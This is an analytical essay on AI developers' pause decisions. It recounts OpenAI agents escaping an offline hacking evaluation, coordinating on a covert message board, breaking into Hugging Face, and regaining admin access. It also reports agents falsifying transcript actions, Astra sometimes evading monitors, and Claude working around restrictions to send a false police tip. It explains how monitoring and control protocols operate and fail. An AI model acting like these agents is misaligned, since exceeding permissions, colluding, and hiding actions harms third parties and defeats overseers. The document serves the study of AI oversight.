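| A warning barely speeds it up | 2% | 2% | 8 years | 0.81 years | 1.28 years | Pause |
| Others are unlikely to find the flaw | 0.5% | 2% | 5 years | 0.20 years | 0.31 years | Pause |
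| Replacement is slow, but the labs keep secrets well | 2% | 0.2% | 8 years | 0.81 years | 0.70 years | Look |

So slow replacement doesn't by itself justify a pause. The case for one depends on how much sooner the replacement would happen if defenders knew. The warnings seem to have had some effect, at least on the companies best able to act. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their plans forward by years, and Cloudflare promised to convert all its products by 2027. A small hospital or a maker of industrial equipment may be much slower.

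The calculation leaves out messages that attackers have already copied. An attacker can read those whenever the flaw comes to light, even after 2035, so replacing the encryption a year earlier protects a year's worth of secrets. This favours looking for the flaw, although old secrets tend to lose value. The calculation also treats a as constant, but rival models are improving, so a is probably rising. A pause of a few months while labs tighten their security is therefore easier to defend than an open-ended one.

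But the calculation also supports part of what the NSA reportedly wanted. Once defenders know an algorithm is weak, developing a finished attack does little to make them replace it sooner, and it gives a thief something far more useful to steal. Pausing that work while continuing to test the new standards would probably be better than either a complete pause or none. The main objection is that some organisations won't spend money on replacement until they see a working attack. A small team could demonstrate the attack on deliberately short keys and keep the method secret, which might be enough to convince them.

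## The warnings before the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In the cases so far, someone in authority made a decision and others argued about whether it was right. But in the weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the people in charge did not know about the most important warnings. Staff noticed signs of trouble three times in six weeks, and each time the agents kept working or soon resumed.

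The agents that broke in were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant each agent to work alone and offline, but agents turned a shared server for software packages into a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR with Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined the attack.

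### Who knew what

The timeline comes mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents | None known |
| About May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees this, and sees an agent using the message board |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detects suspicious activity on the internal network | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advise that the run need not stop |
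| July 4–5 | The agents' activity overloads the server, which goes down | Responders discover an administrator-level compromise and take the server offline |
| July 6 | A rebuilt server goes into service without the old messages | OpenAI reports a flaw to the maker of the server's software |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | OpenAI has approved the restart |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | OpenAI does not notice |
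| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locks them out on July 13 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face discloses the attack, not knowing who was behind it | OpenAI gets in touch as a customer |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity inside OpenAI | Responders start stopping ExploitGym runs |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | It tells Hugging Face, then the public |

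OpenAI therefore took nearly eight weeks after its staff saw the first sign to discover that its agents had attacked another company. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It had some luck, because many of the agents had stopped running early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.

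ExploitGym tests agents on hacking, so a security team would expect some hacking alerts while it runs, which makes the on-call staff's advice on June 27 easier to understand. But the responders had also found the message board, which was not part of the evaluation. Pausing one evaluation would have wasted some computing time and caused a delay. If a pause does 1 unit of harm and prevents an escape that would do 1,000, then by the test from the first section, pausing is better whenever the chance of an escape is above 0.1%.

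In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for the July 5 response were unaware of the message board. By then an internal team had known about it for nearly six weeks and on-call staff for eight days. OpenAI has not explained why the information didn't reach the leaders. METR can't explain this either, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's handling of the incident.

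### The July rebuild

On July 5 the responders treated what they had found as a security fault, and by that standard they responded competently. They preserved the server's storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known route to administrator control. They then switched to a clean server, which cleared the message board as a side effect. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8.

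Repairing the flaw that the agents had used did not change their reasons for looking for one. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the new board. The research model behind most of the attack had also been in training while the first board was running. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, which rebuilding a server could not undo.

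A rebuild can also destroy evidence. OpenAI kept the old storage, so its investigators could later reconstruct much of what had happened. But the rebuild removed signs that might have led someone to read the stored copy, such as a live message board and a server that kept failing. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed, so anyone who checked would have thought the repair had worked. METR's researchers saw only one agent's transcript from before the rebuild and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing nothing critical from the days leading up to it.

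The responders asked how someone took control of the server and how to prevent it from happening again. They apparently didn't ask why agents taking a test had sought control of it, or what those agents would try next. Staff at DuPont's La Porte plant made a similar mistake when they attributed their alarms to a familiar plumbing problem.

OpenAI halted some evaluations between July 5 and July 7. During that time they stayed off by default, and somebody had to approve the restart. Staff used the halt to repair a server, not to find out what the agents were doing, so it achieved little. The blogger thezvi, in *What Happened*, calls letting the models continue "utterly insane". That is harsh on people who didn't know what we know now, but the restart deserved at least as much scrutiny as a decision to stop.

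METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the causes. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Keeping the evaluations off that long would have been a lot to ask on July 7, when the only known damage was one broken server. But OpenAI could have restarted them without the unsolved tasks, or with a few agents and someone checking the server every day for messages. The new board appeared about two and a half days before agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems, so a daily check would probably have found it in time.

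### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed what happens when staff are unsure. It announced the new procedure on August 18 in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), along with a two-week pause in some training. The procedure works like this:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of one), and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems.
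2. Those systems examine the agent's actions and written reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring picks up concerning activity.
4. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert gets top priority and pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour.
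5. If those teams cannot establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that the flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

In June, staff needed a reason to stop the run. This rule makes stopping the default, so the run stops if the evidence is ambiguous or staff disagree. The stop applies only to the activity that set off the alert, and the rest of the company's work can go on.

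However, a person still has to pause the run. If nobody responds to an alert, the run continues, so the default has changed only for alerts that someone is handling. OpenAI says it is working on a system that would end an evaluation when staff don't respond.

The events of July 19 suggest how much the rule might help. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. At 14:43, agents were stealing credentials that let them read 956 stored secrets, such as keys, in OpenAI's own systems. If the alert had been a top-priority page and staff had followed the rule, they would have paused the runs by about 12:35.

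OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and OpenAI wasn't running its monitors on these evaluations. But the claim is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors' ability to catch this type of behaviour, so they ought to do well on it. The agents had also regained internet access about three days before the breach, so a page one day before the breach would have come about two days after they got online. June 27 also showed that a page does not necessarily stop the agents.

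The monitors also depend partly on models writing down what they are doing. Research by Anthropic and others has found that this reasoning is not always accurate (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance of models learning to hide their intentions. The record of their actions may also be unreliable. In small experiments, METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained actions that agents had falsified. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors see. If agents might have tampered with the log, half an hour is not long to prove an alarm false, so there is good reason to pause when the time runs out.

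### What monitoring and false alarms cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use to run, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not say how much of its computing it monitors. If the share were a quarter, monitoring would add 5% to the company's total computing. Monitoring uses this extra computing power even when nothing goes wrong.

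False alarms are a second problem, and OpenAI doesn't report how common they are in any of its accounts. Even a very accurate monitor can produce many false alarms because it checks so many runs. Suppose it examines a million agent runs a week and wrongly gives one in 100,000 a top-priority flag. Staff would be paged for ten false alarms a week, or 520 a year. If a real escape happened once a year, about one alarm in 520 would be real.

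Even so, the pauses may still be worth it. If staff could dismiss four in five false alarms within half an hour, the rest would lead to 104 unnecessary pauses a year. With the same figures as before, those pauses would do 104 units of harm, while the rule would prevent an escape that would do 1,000. The rule would start to do more harm than it prevented at about 1,000 unnecessary pauses a year, or at fewer if each pause idled a large part of the company's chips.

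The bigger danger is probably alarm fatigue among the people who answer 520 false alarms. Staff might still answer their pagers but become quick to declare an alarm false, which satisfies the rule and lets the run continue. Managers could check for this by reviewing a sample of dismissed alarms and occasionally planting a realistic test case.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Pausing would have been nearly useless in another case that July, when Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (October 2026) covered the case.

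This was far less serious than the Hugging Face intrusion, but once Claude had sent the tip, halting the model could not take it back. Only telling the police to disregard the tip could have helped. If a detective had believed it, each day without a correction could have wasted police time or kept an innocent person under suspicion. Anthropic eventually suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as it reported on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The suspension may prevent another false tip, but it did not correct the one already sent.

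The delay included the time Anthropic took to discover what Claude had done and the time it then took to tell others. A notification rule can shorten only the time after discovery.

### Should notification be automatic?

A company could decide in advance that staff must always report certain warning signs, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, to a named person with the power to stop the work. Nobody on call would have to judge whether a sign was serious enough to report. There is a good case for this rule even where the decision to stop is left to judgement.

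Telling someone is much less disruptive than stopping. A short notice takes perhaps ten minutes to write and read, so it is worth sending at a far lower probability of disaster than would justify a pause.

Notices also let one person put the signs together. Suppose agents are escaping in one case in a thousand, and each of three signs is ten times as likely when they are escaping as when they are not. Someone who sees one sign should put the chance of an escape at about 1%, and someone who sees all three at about 50%. The 50% figure assumes the signs are independent. The signs at OpenAI partly reflected the same message board, so the true figure would have been lower. Even so, a leader who had heard about all three would have had more reason to keep the evaluations off than any of the teams did.

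OpenAI already followed a rule of this kind for software flaws. It told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about a flaw within a day or so of finding the compromise, because reporting flaws to the maker is standard practice. It had no equally firm practice of telling its own leaders when agents behaved strangely.

A company also cannot count on the agents to warn it. METR searched its transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered telling a human what other agents were doing, but none of them did. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead.

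OpenAI's plan now includes severity levels that determine which behaviour staff must escalate, and clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve a restart. For outsiders, the technical report commits OpenAI only to coordinating notifications "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the company with most to lose from the news. Fortune reported that OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents took over a wiki, only after Reuters had published a story about it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Companies find it easier to volunteer good news, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI did tell the US government of its own accord that it would delay its Astra model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

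One of the three main objections to automatic notices is alarm fatigue, since a leader who gets forty notices a day will soon stop reading them. Minor notices could go into a daily summary, sorted by the system they concern. The May and June sightings of the message board would then have appeared under the same heading as the July outage. The recipient should also have to record a decision, even if it is to do nothing, because otherwise everyone can assume somebody else is handling it.

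Another worry is that a notice explaining how an agent escaped could leak to attackers, who would find it valuable. Every extra reader makes a leak more likely. But a leader deciding whether to halt a test, or a company checking for a break-in, rarely needs the full method at first. A notice such as "Our agents may have reached your systems on these dates" gives an attacker very little. The technical details can go separately to the people who have to repair the flaw.

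The hardest objection to answer is that the authority may overreact. Amazon's chief executive mentioned a jailbreak to White House officials on June 11, and a day later Anthropic had to withdraw two models worldwide. A developer that remembers this episode will hesitate before sending the government an ambiguous report. It may also fear legal trouble, as in August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR's researchers admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their judgement calls in drafting the report.

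So the threshold for giving notice should depend on who receives it. Inside a company it can be very low, because leaders who overreact will at worst pause their own tests. The owner of an affected system should be told as soon as the developer has good reason to think its agents have acted there, since the owner can change passwords or discard a false tip without shutting down anybody's model. Automatic notice to a government should probably cover only serious events, such as an agent breaking into another organisation's systems, and the government's first response should be a fixed set of questions with a short deadline. An official with broad emergency powers could still ignore that procedure. But withholding notice doesn't remove the risk of overreaction, because officials may still hear about the incident from a competitor, a victim or a reporter, with less of the information they need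 to respond sensibly.

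## OpenAI's partial training pause of August 2026

OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers a single run. In the weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, the company also stopped much larger parts of its research, some for over a month. On August 18 it announced that these stoppages had included a two-week pause in training. Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns.

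A developer that stops everything may have no way to find out whether it is safe to start training again. This can make a training halt hard to get right, even though it should be the easiest kind because no customer loses anything that day.

### What a developer can stop

A company that builds AI models can halt:

- a reinforcement-learning (RL) run, in which a model attempts many tasks, often using tools such as a web browser, and training reinforces whatever earned a high score;
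- tests with tools, such as ExploitGym, in which the model is no longer learning but can still act on the computers around it;
- internal use of a model, for example by staff whose agents write code for them;
- all research computing, which includes the other three as well as monitoring and much of the security work.

Internal use is becoming hard to give up. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, which is doubtful, halting internal use would remove about three-quarters of the organisation's labour. A narrower halt is possible, as when OpenAI paused staff access to a single model built for long tasks, turned the failures it had seen into new tests, and then restored limited access.

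Training is easier to interrupt than deployment because developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers it has learned) made at intervals during a run. If a run saves one every two hours, stopping it at a random moment loses an hour of training on average, and staff can resume from the saved copy a week or a year later. Anthropic also kept the weights when it withdrew Fable 5, but it could not restore the work customers had lost or moved elsewhere. A training halt disrupts no customers, so its main lasting effect is the delay.

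One drawback of checkpoints is that somebody could run or steal them. OpenAI moved the checkpoints of the model behind most of the July attack, and of its close relatives, into restricted storage and deleted the copies left elsewhere. Staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down everything using this family of models, but on July 29 they found another checkpoint still in use.

A checkpoint also preserves whatever the model has learned, including bad behaviour. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised messages between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to this model. Resuming from the latest checkpoint would bring that behaviour back. Developers can return to an earlier checkpoint, but they lose all the training since then, and if the behaviour grew gradually, there may be no checkpoint without it.

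### What OpenAI stopped and when it resumed

The halts overlapped, and OpenAI described them in several separate posts.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | July 20 | Still disabled in the report of August 26 |
| Frontier models in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet | Immediately after the incident | A restricted way to run code returned "fairly quickly", the rest case by case |
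| The research model behind most of the attack, and models derived from it | By July 25, with one more checkpoint on July 29 | No restart announced |
| RL training on the latest models meant for release | For two weeks after the incident | Apparently before August 18, at a smaller scale |
| The largest planned RL run | Before August 18 | August 28 |
| Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | August 7 | Piece by piece, with many tasks still paused on August 18 |

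OpenAI has not given exact dates for the two weeks. It has also been vague about the largest run, which it called "planned" in August but later said it had "restarted". That run was on hold for at least ten days, and for more than five weeks if the hold began when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20.

Forlini reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. OpenAI announced no halt to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Kahn reports that in mid-August, while the largest run was on hold, the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

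### The finding about Astra

Astra, OpenAI's next model, had no part in the Hugging Face attack. But on August 7 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which abilities require which safeguards. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

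Doubt was enough for OpenAI to pause any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

The doubt was justified. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that the model was at the Critical level. Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the host computer. In a test built from 20 recently disclosed flaws, it also found and used two that nobody had known about. If OpenAI had waited for this proof before stopping unprotected work on Astra, it would have run a Critical-level model under its old controls for more than three weeks.

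OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, at first giving only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. The large run that resumed on August 28 was for future versions, so pausing it did not delay this release.

### What the pause cost

OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the cost of the pause itself. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, a rate of $15 million in under three hours.

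The same budget gives a rough idea of what a pause might cost. Two weeks of spending comes to about $1.9 billion. If the paused training would have used a tenth of that, roughly $190 million of computing capacity would have sat idle unless OpenAI used it for other work, as the record number of experiments suggests it did.

Staff time was probably the larger expense. OpenAI president Greg Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems. They had to rebuild the environments where models run code, and tasks could resume only once they met the new rules. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast.

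### When a halt stops the safety work

OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first. This was sensible because it had decided to restart the largest run only once it had better evidence that its models would behave well, and it could get much of that evidence only by running them.

For one test, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added surrounding security systems as bait, which a model could try to break into instead of solving the task. In a simulation without the usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into these systems in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did. A halt to all research computing would have made this test impossible, and OpenAI would have ended the pause knowing little more about Astra's behaviour than it did at the start.

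A blanket halt would also have stopped the investigation. OpenAI used AI monitors to search millions of records from past training and tests for misbehaviour. It also used Astra to look for security flaws in the company's own systems and help fix them. Switching off every model would have stopped the agents from doing further damage, but outside attackers could still have used those flaws, perhaps to steal the checkpoints.

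A company that halts everything therefore cannot run the tests that would show whether it is safe to resume. If it has promised to wait until those tests pass, it will eventually have to break the halt to run them or restart without the results.

Exempting all safety work would be a mistake, though. ExploitGym was itself a safety test, and such an exemption in July would have let it keep running. An exemption should depend on where a model runs and what it can reach, whatever the work is for. OpenAI seems to have followed this principle, since safety work went to the front of the queue but still had to move into the more secure environments.

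### Anthropic's suspension of internet access

The false tip to Philadelphia police was among the unintended actions that Claude took on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic reported on October 9 that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company responded by suspending live internet access, but internal evaluations that did not need it could continue.

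Anthropic had used a broader halt in the summer. On July 23 it began checking old transcripts for signs that Claude had reached the internet during hacking tests, found some suspicious ones, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It did not yet know what had gone wrong, so a wide stop made sense. By October it knew that the harm came from contact with real websites and could remove that contact. A narrower halt like this usually makes tests less realistic, because a copy of a website may not behave like the original, and a model may act differently if it can tell that the site is fake.

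This kind of halt would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because ExploitGym was already supposed to be offline and the agents broke through the restriction. In the incidents that Anthropic uncovered in July, the earliest from April, models that were also not meant to have internet access got it through a configuration error. Suspending access helps only if a technical control enforces it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such control, a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting online. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic also cut off most outbound internet traffic.

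### Is stopping training the safe default?

Halting is usually the safe default for an RL run whose agents use tools, at least for a few weeks. The agents can do harm while the run continues, as OpenAI's did, and checkpoints keep C, the harm done by stopping, low. A model in pretraining isn't acting on anything yet, so halting it prevents little immediate harm and there is usually more time to decide.

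Stopping a run may not leave it in a safe state. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in a shared store and used it to regain administrator access. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. If responders had only stopped the agents, later agents could have resumed their work.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers the need to build defences against dangerous AI the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. But Astra could already look for flaws in OpenAI's systems while the largest run was on hold, so the most urgent defensive work did not depend on that run. Pachocki also wrote that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026), and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace.

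Another objection is that progress speeds up after a pause, because researchers go on finding improvements while the big run waits. If a pause lasts D days, the run has W days of training left, and the improvements make training faster by a fraction g, then the run finishes late by

D − W(1 − 1/(1 + g)) days.

If a 14-day pause leads to improvements that speed up training by 10%, a run with 100 days left finishes only about five days late. At 16%, the delay disappears. This calculation overstates the effect of the pause, because researchers would have found some of the improvements anyway, but it is still a good reason not to judge a pause by how much it delays a model. OpenAI's pause led to stronger isolation and wider monitoring, which would have been worthwhile even if the run had finished on time. The main danger is that a faster run gives staff less time to notice problems. OpenAI reduced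 that danger by restarting at a smaller scale.

Rivals may also catch up, though they can't gain much in two weeks. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, had slowed down too, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had argued that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported.

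### Whether developers can afford to stop

OpenAI paused while it was preparing to sell shares to the public and after Anthropic had overtaken it in annualised revenue, at more than $65 billion against roughly $40 billion. So commercial pressure doesn't always prevent a pause. The pause may also have helped OpenAI keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without it.

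However, OpenAI acted after a public and embarrassing attack. It had not stopped a single evaluation in response to the June alert, which only insiders knew about. Some evidence suggests it has since become more willing to act on private warnings. It paused work on Astra after an internal test result, and *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox* (iPhone in Canada, 2026), which summarises a TIME interview, reports that researchers had also flagged safety anomalies in a major training run before the company paused it. OpenAI's August 18 announcement does not mention those anomalies.

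The episode shows that a rich developer can go two weeks without some of its RL training, and somewhat longer without its largest run, while its products keep earning money and its researchers keep experimenting. It is weak evidence about a halt that lasts six months or covers all research. The damage to the developer probably grows faster than the length of the halt, because it runs out of useful small-scale work for the idle chips and customers start to leave once rivals have clearly better models.

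OpenAI also wrote the conditions for restarting and decided when it had met them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause but argued that what matters is whether labs give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly predicted in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) that the company's pace would from then on depend on progress in alignment and safety.

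Gathering enough evidence to restart training may soon take more than two weeks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra is harder to monitor. It has more control over its written reasoning, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI expanded this type of monitoring during the pause and relies partly on it to judge whether training can safely continue. If later models evade it more often, that evidence will take longer to gather, and OpenAI will be under more pressure to restart without it.

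## Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause alone

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 because its agents had already attacked another company. A developer can also promise in advance to stop if its models become too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its rivals do. Keeping that promise could mean a unilateral halt, in which one developer or country stops while its rivals continue. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023 and dropped it in February 2026, arguing that a careful developer that stops alone could make the world less safe.

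If Anthropic is right, stopping can be the wrong default even for training. Stopping training does little direct harm, but the developers that kept going would pose a danger.

### What Anthropic had promised

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. For example, a model that could help people make biological weapons needed stronger protection against misuse and theft than an ordinary chatbot. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time. In the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause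 dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The October 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Under these versions, the default was to stop if the safeguards weren't ready, so nobody at Anthropic had to make the case for a pause. Anthropic also added the stricter safeguards as a precaution when a model came close to a threshold without clearly crossing it.

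The policy seems to have done some good. To comply with it, Anthropic developed better classifiers for blocking dangerous requests about chemistry and biology, and in May 2025 it activated these protections for some models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following" them unilaterally. For instance, once AI can automate the work of large research teams, they call for a strong argument that even the most capable governments could not steal a model and use it to cause a catastrophe.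 Anthropic's own plan for that stage includes ambitious security research but does not guarantee that the research will succeed.

Anthropic still has some commitments to delay, but they depend on what its competitors are doing. They apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises in version 3.0 |
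|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
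| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless, or nobody can tell | No promise to delay |

The last row covers the cases the other three leave out, and it probably describes the real situation. The two promises to delay require clear or strong evidence about competitors, which competitors have good reasons to keep secret. If Anthropic can't tell how careful a rival is, it may now continue, whereas it previously had to stop if it was unsure about safeguards.

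Anthropic did add some checks. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it decides to go ahead largely because other developers' models pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must explicitly approve the report. Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to encourage regulation. These rules make it harder for the company to continue quietly, but they do not require it to stop.

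### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement.

The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

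The politics had also changed. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.

Finally, some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a RAND Corporation report, which found that security good enough to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

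The security problem is the strongest of these reasons. If Anthropic had promised to wait for protection that nobody can yet build, it might have had to stop for years. It could have kept the promise by defining the required safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it rejected this as against the policy's spirit. The ambiguity of the tests is a weaker reason. Ambiguous results make it harder to persuade others, but a company can still decide in advance to wait if a result is ambiguous, as Anthropic had in effect been doing.

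The company was clearly concerned about competition too. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote that the new system was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But people bind themselves to a commitment because they expect to be tempted to break it later, and Anthropic dropped this one before it reached the highest levels, where the promise would have been hardest to keep.

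In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments, and he asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. The company had always described the policy as a document it would revise, and its board can approve changes proposed by the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Anthropic revised it three more times by the end of May. Such a voluntary promise can still be useful, as the classifiers show, but it can't reliably stop a company whose leaders have come to believe that stopping is a mistake.

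### OpenAI's rival clause

OpenAI had already allowed for careless rivals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the case where another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower its own requirements for that type of capability, provided that it:

- judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
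- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to prove it.

The reasoning is about residual loss, as in Anthropic's later defence of Fable 5.

OpenAI's clause differs from Anthropic's version 3.0 mainly in how it handles uncertainty about rivals. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only after confirming that a rival is behaving badly, so they stay as they are if it can't tell. Anthropic must delay only if it confirms that its rivals are behaving well or are far behind, so it need not delay if it is unsure. OpenAI's clause is therefore safer when information is poor, which it usually is. OpenAI also promises to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it erred on the side of caution with Astra.

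But OpenAI's clause has a weakness, because its safeguards only have to be better than those of the developer that prompted the change. If five developers had similar clauses and one was reckless, the other four could all lower their safeguards to just above the reckless one's. Each might honestly judge that its own change made little difference, but the public would have lost four careful developers. OpenAI's first condition guards against this only if the company considers how its rivals are likely to respond.

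### Why stopping alone might be worse

The argument against a unilateral halt has several steps:

1. Catastrophic risk depends on every leading developer, so one company can't remove it by stopping.
2. While the careful developer waits, less careful ones overtake it. In Anthropic's words, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".
3. The pauser's safety researchers no longer work on the strongest models. They may then miss problems that appear only in those models.
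4. The pauser loses influence over customers, recruits, rivals and governments, so the whole industry becomes less careful.

The third step is the reason Amodei gives for having rejected a pause in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares studying the dangers of the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time.

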